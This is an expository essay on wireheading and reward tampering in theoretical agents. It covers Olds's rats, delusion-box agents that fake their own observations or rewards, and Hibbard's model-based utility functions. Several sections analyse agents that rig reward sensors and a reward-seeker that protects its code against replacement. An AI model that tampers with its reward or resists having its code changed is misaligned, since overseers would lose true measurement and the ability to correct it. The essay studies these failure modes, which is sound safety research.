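# Wireheading and self-deception in agents with hand-specified utility functions

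## Goals scored by the agent and goals scored from outside

Wireheading means getting a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score, instead of achieving what the designers wanted to measure. AI researchers use the word for robots, trained programs and idealised mathematical agents. Self-deception is related, and occurs when an agent comes to hold a belief that its evidence does not support because holding the belief scores well. Whether an agent can gain from either depends mostly on where its score comes from. Designers can write a rule that the agent uses to score the world, or have someone outside the agent judge the results and send it a number.

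*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares the two arrangements using a chess player. In one version, a judge watches the game and sends the agent 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the other, the agent keeps its own representation of the board, and a rule its designers wrote gives 1 to won positions and −1 to lost ones. A moderately capable player will try to win in both versions. A far more capable player with a judge could instead alter its own sensor so that it always reports 1. The player without a judge gains nothing by altering its sensor, because doing so doesn't improve its position on the board.

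Most of the field's vocabulary fits this example. The *state* is how the world really is: where the pieces stand, but also whether the camera works and what the judge is doing. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors report. Cameras can be dirty or badly aimed, so the agent also needs a *belief*, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in. It gets this from its *world model*, an internal account of how the world works, and it uses the same model to predict where each action would lead. A *reward* is a number from an *external evaluator*, here the judge, who could be a person or a program. A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and it is *hand-specified* if the designers write it and the agent computes it. The player with the judge is a reinforcement learning (RL) agent and the other is a utility agent. (For trained systems "RL agent" has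 a looser sense: a reward signal shaped the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent now aims at the signal.)

Neither player knows for certain how a move will turn out, so both go by expected value: they multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results. Everitt and Hutter write B(s | a) for the probability that the agent gives to state s after action a, and B(r | s) for the probability of receiving reward r in state s. Each agent picks the action with the highest value of V:

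RL agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

Utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s)

The first sum runs over all states and rewards, and the second runs over states only. Suppose honest play wins 60% of chess games and loses the rest, so that it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to either agent. Suppose also that an agent that tampers with the sensor runs out of time and loses. The RL agent still expects a reward of 1 from tampering, so it tampers, while the utility agent expects −1 from tampering and therefore plays honestly.

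But the reward sensor is also part of the state. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that equals the sensor's reading, and an agent with that function has as much reason to rig the sensor as any RL agent. So scoring states is not enough, and the utility function also has to depend on the board and ignore the sensor.

### The rats behind the word

In the early 1950s James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, was stimulating rats' brains through implanted electrodes. He was aiming for a region of the midbrain that controls sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed. According to Olds's 1956 account, quoted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), that rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received the current.

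Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, followed up the accident with an experiment. They put rats in a box with a large lever. For three hours each press sent current to the electrode, and then for thirty minutes the lever did nothing. They measured the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. If a rat pressed more with the current on than off, stimulation at that spot worked as a reward. They found many such places, where rats would stimulate themselves "frequently and regularly for long periods of time". They also found places where rats did everything they could to avoid the current, and others where it made no difference.

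In Olds's account, the first rat in the lever box pressed the lever about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. The rat from the corner went without food for 24 hours before Olds put it on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. The current was available halfway down the right arm, and the rat stopped there every time without reaching the food.

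*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes the rats as forgetting to eat and sleep. Olds's account supports the part about food, but the part about sleep seems less clear, at least in these early tests, because the rat from the corner eventually wandered off and took a nap on its first day.

The word came later, from science fiction. In Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, "wireheads" run a current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. It's easy to see why computer scientists borrowed the term, since a rat at the lever gets the reward without the food or water that would normally come with it. But the rat need not be wrong about anything, because nothing in the experiment suggests that it believed it had eaten.

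Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the analogy is exact only for RL agents, whose reward signal corresponds to the electric current. A utility agent has no such signal, so whether it can wirehead depends on what determines its score.

### Four things a score can depend on

The chess player's score could come from any of four sources. If it comes from a reward signal, the agent can cheat by forcing the signal to read 1. If it comes from the agent's observations, the agent can cheat by holding a picture of a won game in front of the camera (Ring and Orseau's "delusion box" formalizes this trick). If it comes from the states that the agent's present model predicts, the agent considers a move, works out which position would follow and applies the utility function to that position. Cheating would then have to exploit a mistake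 in the model, such as counting a losing move as a winning one. If the score comes from the beliefs that the agent will hold later, the agent can cheat by editing its memory so that it will believe it has won.

The table uses the same invented odds as before and the same assumption that any tampering makes the agent lose the game. Another assumption is that the agent's current model is accurate.

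| Action | Score from reward signal | Score from observations | Score from present model's predictions | Score from later beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play honestly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Force the reward signal to 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hold up a picture of a won game | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edit memory to record a win | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Holding up the picture doesn't help an agent that scores its later beliefs, because the agent remembers doing it. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) makes the same point about a cleaning robot that closes its eyes. If the robot updates its beliefs sensibly, it will not conclude that the mess has gone. Editing the memory directly avoids this problem because it involves no evidence. Honest play scores highest only for the agent that scores its present model's predictions.

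### Present predictions and later beliefs

The last two columns are easy to mix up because "an agent that scores the world according to its beliefs" describes both. They differ in whether the agent's present beliefs or its future beliefs count. Suppose the chess player is considering whether to edit its memory. Using its present model, it predicts a future in which the board shows a loss and its memory records a win. An agent that applies its utility function to the predicted board gives this future −1. An agent that applies the function to the predicted contents of its memory gives this future 1. Both agents predict the same events, and neither is confused when it chooses.

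Hibbard's defence of utility agents relies on the first reading, and uses the choice not to become a methamphetamine addict as an example. Hibbard's present model of the world predicts that addiction would damage health and family, which Hibbard cares about now. An addict might be content with the addiction, but that future contentment doesn't count in the decision.

Majha and colleagues represent Hibbard's proposal differently, giving the agent a reward at each step that depends on its belief at that step. As they point out, such an agent may well have a reason to change its belief. I think this is less a refutation of Hibbard's argument than a point about a different agent.

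Much of the disagreement about utility agents arises because defenders and critics have different agents in mind, and each side is right about its own. Defenders are thinking of an agent that scores its present predictions, while critics are thinking of one that scores its later beliefs.

Everitt and colleagues avoid the mix-up by giving every belief two time labels, one for the moment the belief is about and one for the version of the model that produces it. A belief about the board at step 3 can then come from the agent's model at step 1 or from its model at step 2, after more training or some tampering. A designer has to choose between these models in code. A program that looks up the agent's stored belief at the end of each step and records a score is using later beliefs, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

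### Badly written goals and wrong models

Agents also get high scores for bad results without tampering with the scoring. Majha and colleagues recall a well-known case in which an AI system learned to play a boat-racing game. The boat could pick up a stray reward by circling one spot, so it circled and never reached the finish line. The scoring worked as programmed, but the programmers had specified the wrong goal. Similarly, a chess player whose utility function counts captured pieces would take pawns even while being checkmated.

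This is usually called specification gaming. Both it and wireheading involve a gap between the *intended reward*, which the designers had in mind, and the *implemented reward*, which the system actually computes. A badly written goal has this gap from the start, while a wireheading agent opens or widens it. Everitt and colleagues use the term *reward tampering* for an agent's improper influence on the reward process, whether on the reward function or on the information that goes into it. Their term excludes gaming like the boat's. Their example of tampering with the input is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

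The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Everitt and colleagues count tampering with the input as a special kind of gaming, and they note that nobody can identify tampering with a reward function until someone has said which part of the world *is* the reward function. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A better-written goal would have fixed the boat race, but it would not help with the chess player with the judge, because that player's goal was already fine.

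A wrong world model is a separate problem. In Hibbard's example, someone mistakes a pistol on a table for a hair dryer, with fatal results. The person has a sensible goal and has tampered with nothing. Utility agents are especially exposed to this problem. Ideally, their utility would depend on the true state of the environment, but they can only calculate it from a model they have inferred. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that errors in the model therefore become errors in the utility.

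### Why designers use judges anyway

A hand-specified utility function removes the agent's reason to rig its sensor, but people still use judges, mostly because the function is hard to write. Chess is about the easiest case. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) puts it among the environments that designers know completely, so they can program both the model and the utility function in advance. In the physical world, designers know only some of what the agent will meet, and they have to describe what they care about in terms that the agent can match to a model it has yet to learn. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot define this kind of utility function.

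Everitt and Hutter add two difficulties. First, many tasks involve vague concepts, and "make humans happy" is much harder to turn into a formula than checkmate. Second, the utility function must work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which its designers may be unable to read. If the agent is a neural network, it may not be obvious where in the network the chessboard is represented, even when everyone agrees on what a won position is.

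A judge avoids both difficulties. People can reward an agent in proportion to how satisfied they are with its results, without defining satisfaction or understanding how the agent works inside. The judge can also be a program, in which case somebody has still written a scoring rule by hand, as in the boat race. But the rule runs outside the agent and its result has to be sent to the agent, which could interfere with that process. Designers could try to isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that such defences would hold as agents become more capable. They would rather build agents that have no reason to attack it.

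## The delusion box: agents that can rewrite what they see

A hand-specified utility function keeps the chess player from deceiving itself only if the function depends on the board rather than the sensor. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered what happens when utility depends on observations instead. They imagined four extremely capable agents with different goals, each able to rewrite its own observations, and concluded that three would do so, including one whose goal its designers had written by hand.

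### AIXI

All four agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent RL agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts knowing nothing about its environment. Its hypotheses about how the environment works are all the possible computer programs that take in the agent's actions and put out observations and rewards. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. After each observation, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced something else and uses the remaining ones to predict what comes next.

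AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights, though other agents can earn more in some environments. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation. Ring and Orseau still reason about such agents because only an incomputable agent is certain to find the best strategy, so if one deludes itself, a lack of intelligence can't be the reason.

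The agent's *history*, h, is the list of everything it has done and observed so far. Its utility function u gives each history a number, and a weight w sets how much it cares about utility at each future step. The probability that it gives to observing o next, if it takes action a after history h, is ρ(o | ha). The agent calculates values from two formulas:

Value of an action: v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

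Value of a history: v(h) = w × u(h) + the highest v(ha) of any action a

The first formula averages over the observations that might follow an action. The second adds the utility of the present step to the value of the best next action. Since each formula uses the other, the agent in effect works backwards from the end of its planning period. Suppose one action on the last step has a 30% chance of earning a reward of 1 and another has a 60% chance. The agent would choose the second, so the last step is worth 0.6. One step earlier, the agent adds that 0.6 to the utility of the earlier step.

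The utility agent in the previous section summed over states of the world. These formulas instead use histories, which contain only the agent's own actions and observations.

### A box between the world and the agent

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, which produces a true observation o at each step. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent and applies a function d to o, so the agent receives d(o). At first d leaves every observation unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes a program for d as well as an ordinary action in the world. An agent that wanted to see blue sky could send a program that returns a picture of blue sky whatever the weather.

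The box stands for any way an agent might alter its inputs, such as repointing a camera or reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Hibbard considers it a natural way to extend wireheading to agents that have no reward signal. The box is also very convenient, because it never breaks, the inner environment cannot read the box's program, and the agent can keep acting in the world while using it.

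The agent doesn't know at the start that its actions have two components, so it has to discover the box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to be as confident in the box's existence as their arguments require. This isn't guaranteed, since AIXI sometimes stops exploring before it has learned everything that matters.

The four agents use the same formulas and differ only in u and w:

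| Agent | Utility at each step | How future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Equally, up to a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | Each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equally, up to a fixed number of steps ahead |
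| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total starting weight of the programs that still fit its history | Only one step counts, a fixed distance ahead |

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support most of them with "arguments" rather than proofs. Hibbard agrees that these arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. He also points out that they don't depend on AIXI's particular way of assigning probabilities, so an agent with a different prediction method, however good, would have the same reason to use the box.

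### The reward-seeking agent

In this framework, the reward is part of the observation, so the reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace the reward with 1 and leave everything else alone. Ring and Orseau worked out how confident the agent must be in the box to use it. According to LessWrong's short forum entry *delusion box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

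Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects from behaving honestly in a world that has a box. If the box exists, using it brings a reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't exist, suppose that trying to use it brings nothing. Trying is then worth at least P. Honest behaviour earns r if the box exists, and Ring and Orseau generously allow it a perfect 1 if the box doesn't exist. It is then worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will use the box once

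P > P × r + (1 − P)

Collecting the terms with P on the left gives P × (2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that averages 0.5 by honest means will use the box once P exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that averages 0.9 has less to gain, so its threshold is higher, at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. As long as honest behaviour earns less than the maximum, the threshold is below 1, and a sufficiently confident agent will use the box.

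These thresholds are upper limits, and the agent may well start earlier. They assume that honest behaviour earns a perfect score exactly when there is no box, which would be odd. If honest behaviour earned r either way, the agent would compare P with r, and the thresholds would fall to 0.5 and 0.9. If a failed attempt didn't lower its score, because the agent could carry on with its ordinary work in the meantime, any probability above zero would be enough.

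Making the agent better at improving itself wouldn't help either. A Gödel machine is a proposed program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility. Ring and Orseau note that it would also use the box, because its proofs would concern the same reward.

### The goal-seeking agent

The goal-seeking agent has a hand-specified utility function and no judge or reward signal, but the function takes only observations as input.

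Suppose the designers want a robot to bring a parcel to a desk. They write a rule that gives utility 1 once the camera has shown the parcel on the desk in three successive frames. Fetching the parcel and getting those frames honestly would take 10 actions, while the box can supply three fake frames in three steps. Since each step of delay halves the value of success, the two plans compare as follows:

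Use the box: at least P × 2^−3 = P/8

Fetch the parcel: 2^−10 = 1/1024

The robot will use the box once P exceeds 2^−7, or about 0.8%. In general the threshold is 2^(f − a), where f is the number of fake observations and a is the number of real actions.

The threshold is low mainly because the agent is impatient. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of half, the threshold would be 0.99^7, or about 0.93. And if faking the goal took as long as reaching it, the box would offer no advantage. But the calculation favors fetching the parcel by assuming that the robot is certain to succeed. With a 50% chance of success, the threshold would halve.

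Everitt and Hutter compare agents like these to a person deciding whether to enter Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which offers the most pleasant delusions but leaves its user useless to the real world. They say that an RL agent would enter and a utility agent would not. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker would enter, despite its hand-specified utility function, because the function returns 1 for a picture of the parcel just as it does for the parcel. (Everitt and colleagues later put fake observations of this kind into a small gridworld.)

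The goal-seeker also can't see the room while it fakes the parcel, because it has to replace the camera picture itself. The reward-seeker changes only one number and can still see the room. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's use of the box to human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and take in information. They think the agents that blind themselves resemble humans more closely.

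### Predicting and learning

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A box that outputs only zeros is much easier to predict than the world, so the agent has a reason to use it.

Ring and Orseau's argument depends on how many prediction errors the agent makes before it identifies its world. Each error rules out at least half the weight of the programs that still fit, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ of the true program's starting weight in errors. Suppose the true program has a weight of 2^−100, and all programs that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2^−20. The agent would need about 100 errors to identify its world, but only about 20 to become confident that its world has a box. It can then use the box to see only zeros and avoid the remaining 80 errors. The benefit is limited because these environments are deterministic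 programs, so a predictor that never used the box would also eventually stop making errors. In a world as complicated as the real one, though, that could take a very long time.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference, for a history that rules out as many hypotheses as possible. If eight programs with a weight of 1/8 each still fit the history, their total weight is 1 and the agent's utility is −1. An observation that only four of them would produce cuts the total weight to 1/2 and raises the utility to −1/2.

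If the agent sets its delusion box to show only zeros, every program that contains a box would produce the same zeros, so the agent can't use them to tell those programs apart. The total weight of the programs consistent with its observations then can't fall below the combined weight of all the programs with a box. True observations can lower the total further by eliminating most of those programs too, so the knowledge-seeker prefers to look at the world.

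Ring and Orseau argue this only for an idealised version of the agent that knows the true environment when it plans, although its utility still comes from the original weights. They expect the version that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly, but they don't show that it will. They also claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently, so it may still use it occasionally.

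### Agents that can die

So far the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs whatever program is stored there. The agent can now die, meaning that its code can be replaced with code that no longer pursues its goal.

For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at every step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. In one environment, action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it, while action 1 is harmless. After enough experience of this, the survival agent never tries action 0 again, so it would never discover if that action later became safe or even useful.

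Ring and Orseau's most striking result is that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. The argument needs some special conditions:

- The agent's program has only two possible versions, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0.
- The agent can still see the true observation, including the true reward, next to the altered reward.
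- The agent already knows how its environment works.

While its program is intact, the best reward-seeker uses the box to set its reward to 1. Once the simpleton has replaced that program, the reward is 0. The reward-seeker's utility is therefore 1 exactly when its code has survived, just like the survival agent's. Because the box already provides full reward, the agent's only remaining reason to act on the world is to protect its code.

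Ring and Orseau think that the result applies more generally and that real reward-seekers could behave in this way "under reasonable circumstances". The result depends heavily on the conditions, though. If the program could also become a third version that only kept the box set to 1, the reward-seeker would not resist the change, because it protects its code only when its reward depends on it. The survival agent would resist. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a similar choice, in which an agent can have an extremely high reward if it gives up the ability to do anything but a default action, and a utility-maximising agent accepts.

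The result also depends on the range of rewards the designers choose. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death differently, as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that agents like AIXI value death the same as a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1, as long as it has a better option. If all rewards are negative, it will choose certain death whenever it can. This is surprising because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally makes no difference to an RL agent.

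If rewards ran from −2 to −1, even a delusion box could offer at most −1 per step, so death in Martin and colleagues' sense would still be better. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker tries to survive partly because its lowest possible reward is 0 and the simpleton receives that reward.

The step from agents that know their environment to agents that learn about it is also weaker than it looks. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning reward-seeker will come to behave like the survival agent in the limit. But Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the course of action that it is actually following, falls towards zero even when the danger is real. It only ever collects evidence while it is alive, and each narrow escape makes a safe world look more likely. An agent that learns in this way could become reckless where a well-informed survival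 agent would be careful. (Ring and Orseau's environment that deletes the agent for a single step avoids the problem, because the agent comes back and can learn from the experience.)

Ring and Orseau make less definite predictions about the other agents. The goal-seeker needs to see the world to stay safe, but it has to blind itself to use the box. It might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or it might simply pursue the real goal. This problem is easier for the parcel robot, which can reach its goal only once and would have to stay safe for just three steps. It is harder for the prediction-seeker because it wants to keep predicting for as long as it can. Learning about dangers would help it live longer but would also cause prediction errors.

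The knowledge-seeker tries to survive too, since it can't run experiments after something has overwritten its code. But survival isn't enough, because an agent can survive without learning anything. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a simpler agent that scores a point for each surprise, then extend the conclusion to the knowledge-seeker.

### Why not build knowledge-seekers?

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, because it's the only one of their four agents that behaves as its designers intended. This is hard to accept as a remedy for self-delusion. The parcel robot's designers wanted a parcel on a desk, but a knowledge-seeker would deliver it only if doing so was informative, and would be just as willing to take it apart. Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeker's utility function and its way of counting future steps are very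 specialised, whereas designers need an approach that works for many kinds of agent.

The original knowledge-seeker also has trouble with randomness. Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic, so a surprising observation always rules out some possible environment. This is no longer true in a world with real chance events. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that noise then distracts this type of agent from working out which environment it is in. It would keep watching a television showing static, because every frame is unpredictable.

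This could even give the knowledge-seeker a reason to use the delusion box. The zeros were useless to it because it could predict them. If the box had access to a source of true randomness, the agent could fill its observations with random noise and score very well.

A later version fixes the attraction to noise. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, distinguish the original "entropy-seeking" agent from an "information-seeking" one, which scores how much it expects an observation to change its beliefs about which environment it is in. If every hypothesis predicts the same static, watching it doesn't change those beliefs, so the agent gains no utility from it. The information-seeking agent is better at learning about its environment, but its utility still doesn't depend on what happens to the parcel.

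### Dewey and utility over whole histories

In *Learning What to Value*, a paper from the same conference, Dewey (2011) objected that a reward-seeking agent's only goal is reward, whatever its designers hope to achieve with it. The designers can arrange the environment so that the agent earns reward by doing what they want. But this arrangement is part of the environment, and a capable agent can change it to get reward more easily. On this view, an agent that seizes its reward hasn't malfunctioned, because nobody gave it the designers' goal.

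Dewey's first alternative was the *observation-utility maximiser*. It has no special reward signal, and a utility function U scores its entire history of actions and observations:

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

The sum runs over all histories that could follow action a. Reward-seeking is the special case in which U adds up the rewards in the history. Since U can be almost any function, designers can write one that scores what they care about, as far as actions and observations reveal it.

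Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out a rigorous version of AIXI with utilities over histories, but they had to exclude utility functions that leave the agent with no best plan. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5 and pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits earns nothing.

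U determines whether an observation-utility maximiser uses the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker uses it because its U depends only on the observations in the history. But the history also contains the agent's actions, which in this framework include every program it has sent to the box. A designer could therefore write a U that gives 0 to any history in which the agent changed d, and the agent would not use the box.

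This works in theory because the action has a separate, labelled component for the box. A real robot's history would contain motor commands, and the designer would have to know in advance which sequences of commands end with a picture in front of the camera. Everitt and Hutter call this prediction "typically very hard to get right". Dewey next had the agent learn its utility function from evidence, while Hibbard responded by having the agent calculate utility from a learned model of the world.

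## Hibbard's agent: utility computed from a learned model

Ring and Orseau's parcel robot faked its delivery because its designers had written its utility function in terms of camera frames. Hibbard responded in 2012 with an agent that first infers a model of the world from everything it has done and seen. It then calculates utility by applying the designers' rule to the world that the model describes.

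Hibbard got the idea from introspection. His dogs were out of sight, but he believed that they were resting in the kitchen and judged from his mental model that they were reasonably happy. A film viewer, by contrast, sees plenty of events but doesn't add them to a model of the real world.

### From history to utility

As before, the agent's history h lists its actions and observations. A candidate model q is a computer program that takes in the actions and produces observations, and it may include random steps. AIXI keeps every program that fits its history, but Hibbard's agent keeps only the one with the highest value of

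P(h | q) × 2^−|q|

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would have produced the agent's observations, and |q| is the program's length in bits. Suppose one program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise outputs 0. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives them 0.125. If the coin program is two bits shorter, it starts with four times the weight, so the agent prefers it. But after ten observations that include eight 1s, the first program is almost seven times as likely as the coin program to have produced them, and the agent switches.

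Unlike AIXI's calculation, this search can finish. Hibbard showed in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that a program listing the agent's past observations always fits them perfectly. Longer programs cannot score better, so the agent can ignore them. The search would still take far too long in practice, so a real agent would have to approximate it.

In the second step, the agent calculates the utility of a history from the model:

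u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here z is a sequence of the model's internal states, representing one possible history of events the agent did not observe. The agent multiplies the probability of each history by the utility that the designers' rule assigns to it, then adds up the results.

Suppose the parcel robot has programmed the delusion box to show three frames of a parcel on a desk. Its history contains both the frames and the action that programmed the box, so its model might give a probability of only 0.02 that a parcel is really on the desk. If a delivered parcel is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, this history is worth 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02, whereas Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker would have given it 1.

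Hibbard therefore sees no contradiction with their results, which concern utility functions that take only observations as input. Without a record of its actions, an agent couldn't take into account that it had blinded itself.

The 2012 paper uses the same letter for the history that produced the model and the history the agent is scoring. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* separates them. The agent learns the model q from its history so far, then uses q to score the longer histories that might follow, so the score comes from its present model and not from its later beliefs.

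### Betting on a hidden light

Hibbard tested the proposal on two small worlds, and the second is easier to follow. It contains a hidden variable that is either true or false. A coin toss sets the variable every fourth step, and it stays the same in between. At each step the agent predicts the variable's value at the next step, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The agent's observations normally reveal the current value, but the agent also has a delusion box.

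The agent spends a long training period learning how its world works before it switches to the utility function that rewards correct bets. During training, it can discover that the light is separate from its picture of the light. If it uses the box to change the picture for a step or two and then turns the box off, the picture returns to its old value. Something other than the picture must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the light.

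Two more hidden variables count the steps, and the agent can learn these too. It then knows when the next coin toss is coming, though not how it will land:

| Step in the cycle | What happens to the light | Chance of a correct bet if the agent looks | Chance if the box is always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A coin toss sets it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | It stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | It stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
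| 4 | It stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that looks averages (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, the agent doesn't know how any of the coin tosses landed, so it is right half the time and averages 0.5. The agent therefore prefers to look.

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses the box because the box can control the next observation, which the agent has to predict. Hibbard's agent instead predicts the light, which the box can't change.

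### Tracking something the agent never sees

In Hibbard's first example, the agent has to match a variable it can't observe. The world has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, but this result is flipped with probability 0.01. The agent sees s and v unless it turns on the box. It scores 1 whenever its action matches r.

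The agent has to infer that r exists. Apart from the 1% exceptions, its observations usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so tracking the cycle takes at least a third variable. The cycle also keeps its place while the box is on, so the memory must be in the world rather than in the observations. Hibbard used a short program to check 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

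The proof that the agent leaves its sensors alone is short. If r is equally likely to be true or false, the agent averages 0.5 whatever it does. To do better, it must become more confident about r. Its model predicts that turning on the box would hide s and v, so the agent would miss some of the 1% exceptions and its estimates of r would get worse. The agent therefore leaves the box off.

The loss is gradual. By the rules of this world, the agent's guess about r would still be right about 95% of the time after ten steps with the box on, and about 66% of the time after a hundred. In the long run it would fall to 50%. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* puts the figure for an agent that keeps looking at 99%. (Both examples depend slightly on timing. In Hibbard's formal definitions, the agent acts first in each step and observes afterwards. Taken literally, this makes looking worth 0.75 in the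 light example and 1 in this one, which is still well above 0.5.)

The proof assumes that the agent has learned the right model. Hibbard argues that this is overwhelmingly likely after enough training, but doesn't prove it. For example, the 1% exceptions might happen to fall on steps when the agent took a particular action, and the agent could wrongly conclude that the action caused them.

### When does looking pay?

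In both examples the agent only has to guess, and its guesses don't affect what it is guessing about. It loses utility when it can't see because the utility functions reward accurate guesses. Most goals aren't like this, so it isn't clear how well the examples apply to an agent that has to do more than guess.

Hibbard offers a general reason to think they carry over. To increase its utility, the agent has to sharpen the probabilities in its formula, which requires it to keep observing. This is true of an agent that bets, but not of every agent. Suppose that utility is 1 if John Smith is healthy and 0 if he isn't, and that the model gives a 0.7 probability that he is. Without looking, the agent expects a utility of 0.7. If it looks, it has a 0.7 chance of finding a utility of 1 and a 0.3 chance of finding 0, which still averages 0.7, so sharper probabilities alone don't increase its expected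 utility.

Observations become valuable once the agent can act on them. Suppose it has a treatment that cures a sick person half the time but makes a healthy person sick half the time. Treating John Smith without looking would reduce the expected utility to 0.5. Looking first, and treating him only if he is sick, would raise it to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Most real tasks are probably like this, so a model-based agent would usually want to see what it is doing, though not everything all the time. The agent with the hidden light, for example, only needs to look once every four steps, just after the coin toss. It could use the box on the other three and still average 0.875.

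Hibbard concedes a larger exception for deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model can calculate what will happen and so gains nothing from further observation. He states that the argument "only applies to stochastic environments", meaning those with real chance events. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he replies that our universe is fundamentally stochastic and that no agent will ever predict it perfectly.

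I think the concession matters less than it seems to. An agent with no reason to look still has no reason to use the box, because a picture of a healthy John Smith doesn't make him any healthier. The agent is indifferent to the picture, whereas Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker has a reason to seek it.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't amount to a proof about a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter later gave a simple general version for an agent that takes a single action. They split each state into an *inner state*, which is everything apart from the agent's tampering with its sensors, and the tampering itself. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, then expected utility becomes

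V(a) = Σ B(inner state | a) × u(inner state)

The tampering no longer appears in the formula, so the agent can't gain from it. This holds in deterministic worlds too. If tampering can change any state's utility by at most a small amount ε, the agent provably has at most a weak incentive to tamper.

Everitt and Hutter show that the box doesn't benefit the agent, while Hibbard's examples show that it can leave the agent worse off. An indifferent agent might still delude itself by accident, but Everitt and Hutter expect this to be rare because tampering usually takes deliberate effort that the agent could spend on something else. They report that Hibbard told them privately that model-based utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument covers both.

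Their theorem doesn't help if the utility function rewards tampering directly. Designers have to write a utility function that depends on the right part of the world, and they have to do so before the agent has learned what the world contains.

### Finding John Smith in the model

The designers can't refer to variables in a model that doesn't exist yet, so they write a description and a program that searches the learned model for something that fits the description. Hibbard suggests that a person's description could include a name and address, physical characteristics, and pictures or other recordings. The paper assumes that such a program exists and doesn't explain how it would work.

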